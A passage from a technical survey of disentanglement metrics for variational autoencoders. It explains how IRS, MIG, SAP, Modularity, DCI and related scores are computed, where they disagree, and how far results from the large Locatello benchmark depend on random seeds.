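$$\mathrm{IRS}_{ji}=1-\frac{\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{v=1}^{n_i}\max_{x:\,f_i=v}\big|z_j(x)-\bar z_{j,v}\big|}{\max_x\big|z_j(x)-\bar z_j\big|}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of values of factor $i$, $\bar z_{j,v}$ is the average of $z_j$ over images with value $v$, and $\bar z_j$ is the overall average. Each latent dimension keeps its highest score across the factors. The overall score is an average over dimensions, weighted by the denominator, so dimensions that hardly move count for little.

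A score of 1 means the dimension's value never changes while its factor is fixed. Suter and colleagues interpret the score like $R^2$ in regression, with worst-case deviations in place of variance. For the 30-degree rotation, each dimension scores about 0.63 if both factors are spread evenly over the same range. IRS therefore detects entanglement that the other two metrics miss.

Suter and colleagues argue that averages can hide rare but large effects, or several small effects that add up. Their example is a latent dimension from a DIP-VAE trained on dSprites. Among the 50 latent dimensions in their five models, it ranked in the top 18% by DCI's measure of disentanglement and the top 33% by Modularity, but in the bottom 4% by IRS. On average its value was almost a linear function of scale, though changing the position or orientation could still move it considerably.

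The drawback is that a maximum can depend on a few images. Suter and colleagues say that outliers are generally not a problem because the method compares averages, but on a complete grid, fixing every factor leaves exactly one image, so there is nothing to average. One badly encoded image in each group can then lower the score for a dimension that is accurate everywhere else. This sensitivity to the worst case is useful for a robot that must never confuse colour with shape, but may not be for someone comparing typical behaviour.

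IRS can also handle correlated factors, provided they don't cause each other. Suter and colleagues give the example of 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Their general estimator gives less weight to images with common combinations of factor values and more to those with rare ones, which approximates what would happen if someone set the factors independently. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of images, but the number needed to cover the combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors.

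### Estimating the factor–latent table

MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI don't require a fixed factor. They need only a sample of images with known factor values, from which they estimate a table with a row for each factor and a column for each latent dimension. The benchmark uses three kinds of table:

| Metric | Entry for one factor and one latent dimension | Images |
|---|---|---|
| MIG and Modularity | mutual information, with the latent dimension in 20 bins | 10,000 |
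| SAP | accuracy of a linear classifier that sees only this dimension | 10,000 for training, 5,000 for testing |
| DCI | importance of this dimension in boosted trees that see all dimensions | 10,000 for training, 5,000 for testing |

**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To estimate it, the benchmark sorts the values of a latent dimension into 20 bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each factor value:

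$$I(f;z)=\sum_a\sum_b P(a,b)\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the proportion of images with factor value $a$ and latent bin $b$, $P(a)$ is the proportion with factor value $a$, and $P(b)$ is the proportion with latent bin $b$. The result is 0 if the factor and the latent bin are independent. It cannot exceed the factor's entropy $H(f)$, which is the uncertainty about the factor before observing the latent dimension. If the factor has $n$ equally likely values, its entropy is $\log_2 n$ bits.

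Mutual information can detect curved and non-monotonic relationships, but its estimate depends on the number of bins. Twenty bins can carry at most 4.3 bits, while the 40 orientations in dSprites have an entropy of 5.3 bits and the 183 car models in Cars3D have 7.5 bits. Binning only the latent dimension and dividing the mutual information by the factor's full entropy therefore limits even a perfect encoding to 0.81 for orientation and 0.58 for car model. Locatello and colleagues also use 20 bins to compute the entropy, which avoids this ceiling but merges factor values. Suter and colleagues found that using more than 20 bins made no notable difference to Modularity in their experiments.

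SAP is based on **predictability**, or how well a simple model can recover a factor from one latent dimension. Three groups compute SAP differently. Kumar and colleagues use the $R^2$ of a linear regression for continuous factors and a classifier for discrete ones. Locatello and colleagues treat all factors as discrete, because regression on the number that encodes a shape would be meaningless, and train a linear support vector machine with the regularisation parameter $C$ set to 0.01. Carbonneau and colleagues use decision trees for categorical factors.

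The choice also affects the highest possible score. A dimension unrelated to the factor has an $R^2$ of about 0, but a classifier using it can still be right a third of the time if the factor is one of three equally common shapes. The gap between a perfect dimension and an unrelated one is then 0.67 instead of 1. For a factor with two values, such as size in MPI3D, it is 0.5. Even a dimension that orders 32 positions perfectly may have a low entry, because the linear classifier separates middle values poorly.

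**Importance** is the measure DCI uses. Eastwood and Williams trained a model to predict each factor from the whole representation, then examined which latent dimensions the model used. Their models were either lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, or random forests. The benchmark uses gradient boosted trees, which predict a factor through many successive splits on latent dimensions. A dimension's importance is its share of the total improvement from the splits.

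These shares add up to 1 for each factor, even if the trees predict it badly. A factor missing from the representation therefore still has a full row of importances, spread over whichever dimensions the trees used. This is a good reason to report DCI's informativeness, the accuracy or error of the predictions, next to its other two scores. Carbonneau and colleagues turn the mean squared error into a score with $1-6\cdot\mathrm{MSE}$, because two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. They set negative results to 0.

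Minor random forest settings can change the importances. Suter and colleagues used 50 trees and let each split consider only one randomly chosen dimension. They explain that if a split can choose among several, a better dimension may always be available, so a moderately useful one is never chosen and its importance comes out too low.

### Reducing the table to one number

$R_{ij}$ is the entry in the row for factor $i$ and the column for latent dimension $j$, where there are $K$ factors and $d$ latent dimensions.

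**MIG** takes the two largest entries in each row, subtracts the second from the first, divides by the factor's entropy, and averages over the factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_{i,\text{1st}}-R_{i,\text{2nd}}}{H(f_i)}$$

Chen and colleagues chose not to average the largest entry alone because they wanted the score to fall in two cases: rotation, where two dimensions each hold some information about the same factors, and duplication, where a second dimension repeats what the first already captures.

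The original version also differs from the benchmark's in that its estimates use the encoder's noisy distribution, not just the means, and the entire data set. The noise lowers the information in a dimension, so the two versions can give the same model different scores.

**SAP** makes the same subtraction on the table of predictabilities, without dividing by entropy:

$$\mathrm{SAP}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(R_{i,\text{1st}}-R_{i,\text{2nd}}\big)$$

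**Modularity** works down the columns. Ridgeway and Mozer compare each latent dimension with an ideal one that has the same largest entry and zeros everywhere else. For dimension $j$, the score is

$$M_j=1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq i^*}R_{ij}^2}{(K-1)\,R_{i^*j}^2}$$

where $i^*$ is the factor with the largest entry in the column. The overall score is the plain average over dimensions. It is 1 if every dimension is informative about one factor, and 0 if every dimension is equally informative about all of them.

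Modularity does not measure whether the representation leaves out a factor. If all ten dimensions encoded only size, the score would still be 1. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore pair it with an explicitness score. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression on the whole representation to separate that value from the rest. They then average the areas under the classifiers' ROC curves. Each area is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with that value above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

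**DCI disentanglement** also works down the columns. It divides each entry by the column's total and measures how concentrated the resulting proportions are:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k}R_{kj}},\qquad D_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

$D_j$ is 1 if dimension $j$ matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is $\sum_j\rho_jD_j$, where the weight $\rho_j$ is the total of column $j$ divided by the total of the whole table.

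**DCI completeness** applies the same idea to the rows:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k}R_{ik}},\qquad C_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{d}Q_{ij}\log_d Q_{ij}$$

Carbonneau and colleagues take the plain average of $C_i$ over the factors.

Modularity and DCI disentanglement are meant to measure the same property, but they can give very different scores. Suppose there are two factors and a latent dimension has the entries 0.9 and 0.3. Modularity squares the entries, so the smaller one has little effect and the score is 0.89. DCI turns them into proportions of 75% and 25%, which gives a score of only 0.19. Calling the dimension "almost disentangled" because of the first score or "badly entangled" because of the second would therefore reflect the formulas more than the representation.

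Both formulas also depend on the number of factors listed. A dimension that is equally informative about two factors, and about no others, scores 0 on both metrics if only those two are listed. If five are listed, it scores 0.75 on Modularity and 0.57 on DCI disentanglement.

### Two codes that reverse the ranking

Consider two codes, each with three latent dimensions, for images with two factors. Each factor has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. To isolate the second step, apply every reduction to the same tables:

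| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A, factor 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Code A, factor 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Code B, factor 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Code B, factor 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Code A stores two imperfect copies of factor 1 in separate dimensions and factor 2 in a third. Code B stores both factors in $z_1$ and leaves the other two dimensions unused. This is possible if $z_1$ has four levels, one for each combination of factor values, plus a little noise.

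For MIG, factor 1 in code A has a gap of $0.6-0.6=0$ and factor 2 has a gap of 0.9, so the average is 0.45. In code B, both gaps are 0.9. SAP's subtraction gives the same results here because both entropies are 1.

In code A, every column belongs to one factor, so all three dimensions have a DCI disentanglement score of 1. In code B, $z_1$ matters equally for both factors, so it scores 0. The other columns have no weight.

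Code A splits factor 1 evenly between two of the three dimensions, so the DCI completeness for that factor is $1-\log_3 2\approx0.37$. Factor 2 scores 1, so the average is about 0.68. In code B, each factor occupies one dimension and scores 1.

| Reduction | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| SAP | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 | 1 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0, if unused dimensions are left out |
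| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |

The ranking reverses because the formulas compare different things. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness score each row separately, so they penalise a factor that appears in several dimensions but not a dimension that holds several factors. Modularity and DCI disentanglement score each column separately, so the reverse is true of them. Locatello and colleagues therefore class MIG and SAP as measures of compactness, although their creators presented them as measures of disentanglement.

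Most people would probably call code A more disentangled, because changing $z_3$ changes factor 2 without affecting factor 1, and no dimension of code B does this. But a user who sees only MIG would choose code B.

Changing the table can also change a metric's score. If each row had to add up to 1, as with tree importances, code A would have rows (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and code B would have (1, 0, 0) twice. MIG's subtraction would then give 0.5 for code A and 1 for code B, while the DCI scores would stay the same. Locatello and colleagues separate the two steps in their experiments by applying every reduction to every kind of table. They can then tell whether two metrics differ because they define disentanglement differently or because they measure the strength of the relation between a factor and a dimension differently.

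The metrics that fix a factor cannot be computed from these tables, but they can be computed for noiseless versions of the codes. In these versions, both copies in code A are exact, and code B has $z_1=2f_1+f_2$, where each factor is 0 or 1. Code A scores 1 on BetaVAE, FactorVAE and IRS. Code B scores 0.67 on IRS and 0.5 on FactorVAE. The FactorVAE score is at chance because only one dimension remains, so it gets every vote.

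On the BetaVAE metric, code B scores over 99%. Fixing factor 1 leaves an average difference of about 0.5 in $z_1$, and fixing factor 2 leaves about 1, because factor 1 moves $z_1$ twice as far. With 64 pairs, the classifier can almost always distinguish these two averages. A single dimension that mixes all the factors can therefore score almost perfectly, as long as each factor moves it by a different amount.

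### Unused latent dimensions

Trained VAEs often leave some latent dimensions unused, and how these are counted can determine a score, as it does for code B. The Modularity formula gives 0 divided by 0 for an unused dimension. Code B scores 0 if such dimensions are counted as 0 or left out, and 0.67 if they are counted as 1 on the grounds that they don't mix any factors. Counting them as 1 would also give 0.9 to a ten-dimensional code that leaves nine dimensions unused and mixes all the factors in the other.

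In practice the entries are rarely exactly 0, because mutual information estimated from a finite sample is usually slightly positive even for unrelated quantities, but this doesn't solve the problem. If an unused dimension has estimates of 0.02 and 0.01, Modularity uses only their ratio and gives the dimension a score of 0.75. The plain average then gives this score, which comes from noise, the same weight as the score of a dimension that carries real information. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) leaves Modularity out of its main ranking because of its high chance level. It also leaves out DCI completeness, which measures compactness rather than the separation of factors, and keeps DCI disentanglement, DCI informativeness and IRS.

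DCI disentanglement handles unused dimensions better because $\rho_j$ gives them little or no weight. Unused dimensions can inflate completeness, however, because the base of its logarithm is the total number of latent dimensions. Adding seven unused dimensions to code A raises its completeness from 0.68 to 0.85, even though the code stores the factors in the same way. Completeness scores are therefore not directly comparable between models with different numbers of latent dimensions.

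MIG and SAP don't average over dimensions, so an unused dimension can only serve as a harmless second-best entry. SAP also sets a dimension's entries to 0 if its variation falls below a chosen threshold. Such thresholds matter more when a metric uses the encoder's means, because a nearly unused dimension may have means that differ by only a hundredth of the encoder's noise. If the 20 bins cover just that narrow range, the estimated relationship with a factor can still be strong, even though the noise would have hidden it from the decoder during training.

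MIG-sup, a variant of MIG, takes the difference between the two largest entries in each column instead of each row. It averages these differences over the "meaningful" dimensions, which makes the choice of threshold explicit. Code A scores 0.7 and code B scores 0, the same order as under DCI disentanglement. But Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the threshold can change the score greatly, and that there is no objective way to set it without already knowing the right answer. They count every dimension in their own implementation.

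Suter and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared five trained models. β-TCVAE came first on IRS and last on DCI disentanglement, and they attribute its low DCI score partly to the small number of dimensions it used. Their explanation of the averaging is confusing. The main text says that DCI takes a plain average and Modularity weights the dimensions by importance, but their appendix gives the weighted formula for DCI, and Ridgeway and Mozer define Modularity with a plain average. Comparing published scores requires checking the weights and cut-offs in the code as well as the name of the metric.

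## Comparing metrics on thousands of trained models

Metrics that disagree about an invented code might still agree about the models people actually train. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by training more than 12,000 VAEs on seven data sets and scoring them with six metrics. The 2020 version added the MPI3D data set and the IRS metric, bringing the totals to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven metrics. The study became a turning point for the field because the scores depended heavily on settings and random seeds, and less on the training objectives that researchers had been competing to improve.

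### One protocol for six methods

The study covers β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six regularisation strengths, such as β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 for β-VAE, and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. This gives 1,800 models per data set, or 12,600 for seven sets and 14,400 for eight. (Google puts the first total at 12,800.)

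Only the objective, the strength and the seed varied. Every model had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions, and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 images. The researchers chose the strengths in advance, partly from values recommended in the literature, and added none after seeing the results. Repeating the first version of the study would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor, so they released their code and more than 10,000 trained models. Other researchers later used these models to test explanations of the results.

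Some papers still follow the protocol. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same six values of β, ten latent dimensions and 300,000 training steps on Cars3D and Shapes3D, but with 10 seeds instead of 50.

### How far the metrics agree

Locatello and colleagues compared the metrics by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most metrics correlated strongly on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, but only mildly on the other five datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics agreed closely with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

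Modularity was the main exception, and IRS also agreed poorly with the other metrics. The IRS result surprised Locatello and colleagues because IRS should in theory agree with BetaVAE and FactorVAE. When the factors are independent, holding one factor fixed and changing one factor should test the same property. They suspect that the disagreement comes from how IRS is computed. A likely reason is that IRS uses the largest deviation in each group of images, while the other two use averages or variances.

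The 1,800 models include failures, which also makes a strong correlation across them weaker evidence. AnnealedVAE did poorly on Scream-dSprites, where the choice of method alone accounts for 90% of the variance in BetaVAE scores. The metrics may agree on that dataset largely because they all give the same bad models low scores, which would not help someone choose between two decent ones.

Two models trained on Shapes3D show how large the disagreement can be:

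| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

In latent traversals, the FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I models look about equally disentangled. If anything, Locatello and colleagues prefer the DIP-VAE-I model, because one dimension of the FactorVAE model slightly changes the object's shape along with its main factor. The FactorVAE model's MIG score is twice as high, but its DCI disentanglement score is lower. This may be because the DIP-VAE-I model keeps all ten dimensions active, although Shapes3D has only six factors. If the spare dimensions repeat factors that other dimensions already encode, MIG falls but DCI disentanglement does not.

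Such disagreements affect which model people choose. When Carbonneau and colleagues simulated practitioners who tune a model's settings to maximise a metric, two practitioners using different metrics would have picked different models, even when both metrics were meant to measure the same property.

Published comparisons have the same problem. On Cars3D, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* reports scores of 0.877 on the FactorVAE metric and 0.365 on DCI for its own method. An earlier method, DisDiff-VQ, scores 0.976 and 0.232, so either method could rank first depending on the metric.

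The conclusion of the 2020 version is evidently missing a "not" where it states that the metrics "do measure the same notion of disentanglement", since the study's detailed discussion says the opposite.

### Crossing every table with every reduction

MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI each compute a table relating factors to latents, then use a formula to reduce it to a score. When the metrics disagree, the cause could be the tables or the formulas. To separate the two, Locatello and colleagues applied every formula to all three kinds of table, which contain mutual information, the accuracy of linear support vector machines (SVMs) or importance in boosted trees.

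With the table held fixed, the MIG, SAP and DCI completeness reductions always correlated strongly, which is consistent with their formulas all measuring compactness. The MIG and SAP reductions agreed less with DCI disentanglement, which measures modularity. Modularity's agreement with the others varied widely from table to table.

In their published forms, however, MIG ranks models more like DCI disentanglement than like SAP, even though MIG and SAP use nearly the same subtraction. This is because MIG's mutual information table and DCI's tree importance table tend to have the same largest entries, while SAP's SVM table has a long tail of smaller ones. Locatello and colleagues think this tail comes from chance correlations and difficulty fitting a separate classifier to each latent dimension. The similar rankings therefore partly hide the fact that MIG and DCI disentanglement define "disentangled"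 differently.

Changing the table while keeping the same reduction usually changed the ranking of the models, and how much it changed depended on the data set. The MIG and SAP reductions were less sensitive to the choice of table than those of Modularity and DCI disentanglement.

The choice of table can also change which factors appear most entangled in a single model. The researchers treated each table as a network of links between factors and latent dimensions, with the entries as link strengths. They deleted all links below a threshold and checked which factors were still connected through a shared dimension. They repeated this at many thresholds to find the most entangled factors. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI disentanglement score, these were object colour and size using tree importance, but viewing angle and wall colour using mutual information. Someone trying to improve that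 model would work on different factors depending on the table.

Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI reduction, computed from tree importance or mutual information, and ideally from both. It penalises dimensions that mix factors, which MIG and SAP do not, and they argue that applications such as fairness rely on this property. DCI disentanglement was one of the reductions more sensitive to the choice of table, but computing it from both tables at least shows when the result depends on the estimate.

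The metrics also agree partly because the models are VAEs. The formulas differ most when one factor occupies several dimensions or several factors share one. Locatello and colleagues found that their models tended towards one-to-one codes or codes where all the factors are mixed together, and the formulas largely agree on both. Other encoders may not follow this pattern. When *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) added BYOL, a self-supervised method with a high-dimensional representation, to the comparison, the ranking of methods varied between metrics, and BYOL's position changed the most.

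### Scoring with 10,000 or 100 labelled examples

A score also depends on which labelled images are in the sample. Locatello and colleagues computed the metrics twice for each model and compared the two rankings. The rankings were similar with 10,000 examples but much less stable with 100. Rankings by FactorVAE and IRS were the most stable, followed by those by DCI disentanglement and MIG.

On some datasets, 100 examples are too few. Cars3D has 183 car models, so a sample of 100 images must leave out at least 83 of them. Even if the ranking of 1,800 trained models of very different quality is stable with 10,000 examples, two similar models may still switch order.

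Using simulated data with five factors, Joshi and colleagues found that DCI and MIG needed at least about 500 samples for trustworthy estimates. Metrics based on simple correlations between factors and latent dimensions were already stable at 50 samples.

### Method, regularisation strength and seed

Locatello and colleagues tested how well a model's training method and regularisation strength predict its score. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and strength together explained 59%. The researchers attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed.

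These percentages come from the first version, with seven data sets and six metrics. The 2020 text repeats them, but its full table of results gives averages of 43% and 64%. The increase comes from adding MPI3D and IRS. Averaging the table over the eight data sets shows how much the metrics differ:

| Metric | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed: lowest and highest data set |
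|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 41% | 62% | 7% (Scream-dSprites), 95% (Cars3D) |
| FactorVAE | 43% | 60% | 16% (Scream-dSprites), 75% (Noisy-dSprites) |
| IRS | 71% | 90% | 3% (Cars3D), 18% (Shapes3D) |
| MIG | 35% | 63% | 11% (SmallNORB), 71% (Noisy-dSprites) |
| SAP | 28% | 47% | 22% (SmallNORB), 87% (Cars3D) |
| Modularity | 41% | 54% | 27% (SmallNORB), 62% (dSprites) |
| DCI disentanglement | 43% | 74% | 10% (SmallNORB), 58% (Noisy-dSprites) |

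IRS depends least on the seed, but this does not make it the most accurate metric, because a repeatable metric can still measure something other than disentanglement.

The percentages are shares of the variance, so the seed could account for 95% of a very small spread. The remainder also includes noise from the random images used for scoring, though this should be small with 10,000 examples. The shares depend on the study's design. A wider range of strengths would probably have increased the share due to strength, and leaving out a method that failed on one data set would have reduced the share due to method.

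However, plots of the individual scores support the main conclusion. The score ranges for different methods overlap heavily, and no method is consistently best. On Cars3D, a lucky run with a poor regularisation strength often beats an unlucky run with a good one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), written for practitioners, concludes that it is unclear which method to use.

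### What a single run can show

Suppose a paper trains its new method once, trains a rival once, and reports the higher score as an improvement. The benchmark's original percentages allow a rough estimate of how much this is worth. Set the total variance of the scores to 1, with 0.37 due to method, 0.22 to strength and 0.41 to seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds then have a typical difference (one standard deviation) of

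$$\sqrt{2\times0.41}\approx0.91$$

The corresponding figure for the true averages of two methods picked at random is

$$\sqrt{2\times0.37}\approx0.86$$

A gap between two single runs is therefore about as large when only the seed differs as the gap between two methods' true averages.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that one run of each identifies the better of two randomly chosen combinations of method and strength is

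$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.59}\approx0.78$$

Guessing would be right half the time. If the aim is to find the method with the better average, and the strengths are also random, 0.37 replaces 0.59 and the chance of being right falls to 71%. These figures are for random pairs, and a new method and its strongest rival are usually closer than a random pair, so a single run of each is less informative.

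A more recent test gives an idea of the spread in actual scores. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) trained several kinds of VAE with different seeds. On dSprites, β-VAE's DCI score ranged from 0.157 to 0.471, with a standard deviation of 0.129. If two methods both vary this much, the gap between their averages has to exceed the following values to be larger than two standard errors:

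| Seeds per method | Gap in DCI score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.05 |

Some models' scores vary less. In the same experiments, FactorVAE's DCI score on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of only 0.031, which would cut these gaps to about a quarter. The spread also depends on the metric. Over ten seeds, *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) found standard deviations of about 7 to 14 points out of 100 for plain VAEs on the FactorVAE metric and a variant of it. Researchers who run each method only once cannot estimate the spread of their own results.

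Reporting the best of several runs is worse than reporting a random one because it biases the score upward. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For β-VAE on dSprites, that would raise the reported DCI score by about 0.20 without any improvement in the method.

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) treats the starting weights as one more setting to tune. It trains ten seeds for each combination of settings, chooses the combination whose best seed has the highest disentanglement score, and reports the mean and standard error for that combination. Reporting the mean limits the bias, but selecting by the best seed still favours settings whose results vary widely between seeds. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) also trains ten seeds,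 but reports only the one with the lowest reconstruction error in each family of models. It calls this a best-case protocol and lists it as a limitation.

### Total correlation in means and in samples

Stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of β-VAE's and β-TCVAE's noisy samples but raised that of their means, which most metrics score. To measure this, Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted one normal distribution to the means and another to the samples, and computed the total correlation of each:

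$$\mathrm{TC}=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_j\log C_{jj}-\log\det C\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the latent dimensions. The result is 0 if the dimensions are uncorrelated and grows as they become easier to predict from one another. A high value is clear evidence of dependence, but a low value does not rule out nonlinear relationships.

For many models, the total correlation of the means was much higher than that of the samples. As regularisation grew stronger, the means became more correlated in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and less sharply so in FactorVAE. The total correlation of the means was very high for AnnealedVAE but stayed low for DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts directly on the means. DIP-VAE-II, which penalises the samples, produced nearly uncorrelated means on Shapes3D but not on dSprites or MPI3D.

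Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, explain how this can happen. They prove that, for normally distributed means, the total correlation of the samples can stay below a fixed limit while that of the means grows without bound. In their example with two latent dimensions, the second mean is always one-tenth of the first, so the two are perfectly correlated and their total correlation is infinite. The first mean has a variance of 1 and the second 0.01. The samples add independent noise, with variance 0.01 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. Both samples then have a variance of 1.01, and their covariance is still 0.1. Their correlation is therefore only about 0.1 and their total correlation about 0.005 nats, because most of the variance in the second dimension is now noise.

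Cheng and colleagues propose an extra penalty that keeps the noise small, so that samples behave more like means. In their experiments, the penalty greatly lowered the total correlation of the means.

The decoder can hardly use the second dimension in the example. In *Be More Active!*, Bonheme and Grzes (2021) tested whether such dimensions cause the gap in real models. They analysed 9,000 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released, covering five methods and six data sets. They called a dimension passive if the encoder's noise stayed at the prior's level for every image, active if the noise was always small, and mixed otherwise.

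Removing the passive dimensions closed most of the gap in total correlation between the means and the samples. For β-TCVAE on Noisy-dSprites, the total correlation of the means rose to about 2 with all dimensions included, but stayed below 0.04 without the passive ones. The active dimensions were about as uncorrelated in the means as in the samples. This makes the original finding less worrying, because the dimensions the decoder relies on have not become more entangled.

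Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, found the same pattern in 180 newly trained models. Active dimensions had an average absolute correlation of 0.03 to 0.04 with one another. Passive dimensions had correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, with active dimensions and with one another.

Clapham and colleagues also found that passive dimensions can hold information about the factors at a very small scale. One β-VAE trained on dSprites had 128 latent dimensions, 118 of them passive. A classifier given only the means of those 118 identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. When they used noisy samples instead of means, passive dimensions gave only chance accuracy.

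MIG and DCI can pick up this signal in the means, even though the decoder could not use it. A user can check for this by computing the score with and without the passive dimensions.

### Limits of the benchmark

Locatello and colleagues tested only images, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values were all equally common. They kept the architecture, number of latent dimensions, optimiser, batch size and reconstruction loss fixed, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. The benchmark used batches of 64 images, while Chen and colleagues had used 2,048 for β-TCVAE and the original DIP-VAE experiments had used 400. However, Chen and colleagues had found that small batches did β-TCVAE little harm. A method might also have done better at a regularisation strength other than the six tested.

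More varied training could address these gaps, but it could not show which metric is right when two disagree. Nobody knows the exact relationship between the factors and the latent dimensions of a trained model, so there is no correct score to compare with. For this reason, Carbonneau and colleagues consider it hazardous to compare metrics on learned representations.

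## Testing metrics on representations built by hand

A low score for a trained model could come from the learning method, the data or the metric, as Zhang and Sugiyama point out in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023). To rule out the first two, researchers test the metric without images or a network. They draw factor values at random, compute latent vectors from them with a formula they choose, and apply the metric to this hand-built representation. Every metric should give the maximum score if each latent dimension copies one factor, and a measure of modularity should give 0 if each dimension mixes all the factors equally.

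A surprising score on such a test has two possible explanations. The metric may correctly measure a different property from the one the user wants. For example, MIG gave 0.9 to the code that held both factors in one dimension, which is a correct score for compactness. Or the metric may fail to measure the property it was designed to measure, as the FactorVAE metric does when it gives a perfect score to a rotated representation. Reporting a second metric that measures the missing property solves the first problem but not the second.

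### Two requirements and their counterexamples

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, judged each metric only by the property it is meant to measure. They required a high score for every representation that has the property and a low score for every representation that lacks it. They treated BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement as measures of modularity, and SAP and MIG as measures of compactness. Only MIG met both requirements:

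| Metric | Low score despite the property | High score without the property | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | several of $K$ factors missing: $3/K$ | each dimension copies one of two factors at random: 0.997 | neither |
| FactorVAE | several of $K$ factors missing: $3/K$ | each dimension is a weighted sum of all factors: 1 | neither |
| DCI disentanglement | many small leaks from other factors: 0.6 | one factor barely encoded: 0.957 | neither |
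| SAP | each dimension is a factor to the 15th power: 0.32 | an extra dimension mixes high powers of two factors: about 0.90 | neither |
| MIG | none | none | both |

(For SAP's high score, Sepliarskaia and colleagues report 0.98, but calculating $R^2$ directly gives 0.90.)

The counterexample for FactorVAE is easy to check by hand. It has three independent factors with a standard normal distribution, and three latent dimensions:

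$$\begin{aligned} z_1&=0.5f_1+0.4f_2+0.5f_3\\ z_2&=0.4f_1+0.5f_2+0.5f_3\\ z_3&=0.4f_1+0.4f_2+0.6f_3 \end{aligned}$$

The variance of $z_1$ is $0.25+0.16+0.25=0.66$. Fixing $f_1$ removes 0.25 of this and leaves 0.41, or 62%. The same calculation for every pair gives the share of variance that remains:

| Fixed factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | **0.62** | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| $f_2$ | 0.76 | **0.62** | 0.76 |
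| $f_3$ | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.47** |

The smallest entry in each row is in a different column, so the majority vote always identifies the fixed factor. Random error in the batches hardly matters, because the three dimensions depend on the remaining factors in similar proportions and their variances rise and fall together. With batches of 128, Sepliarskaia and colleagues obtained a score of 1. Yet $z_1$, the dimension that the vote assigns to $f_1$, depends just as strongly on $f_3$. DCI's disentanglement formula would give about 0.04 if the factor–latent table contained each factor's share of the variance.

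BetaVAE fails in a similar way. In its counterexample, $z_1$ equals $f_1$ for a random half of the images and $f_2$ for the rest, and the other two dimensions do the same with other pairs of factors. When two images share $f_1$, both values of $z_1$ come from $f_1$ only a quarter of the time. For factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, this lowers the average difference from 0.33 to 0.25. The drop is small, but averaging over 128 pairs lets the linear classifier detect it. Both metrics therefore fail to measure what they were designed to measure, since they only test whether the fixed factor can be identified.

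Some of the other counterexamples are less damaging. A representation can be modular and still leave out most factors, so a score of $3/K$ is too low by the strict definition, but many users would want such a representation to score low. DCI's 0.957 comes from a table in which one dimension has an importance of 1 for its factor, while the other has only 0.09 for its own factor and 0.01 for the first dimension's factor. This representation's main fault is that it barely encodes one factor, which DCI is supposed to measure with its separate informativeness score.

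For DCI's low score, the example has 11 factors. Each dimension gets 80% of its importance from one factor and 2% from each of the other ten, so its score is

$$1+0.8\log_{11}0.8+10\times0.02\log_{11}0.02\approx0.6$$

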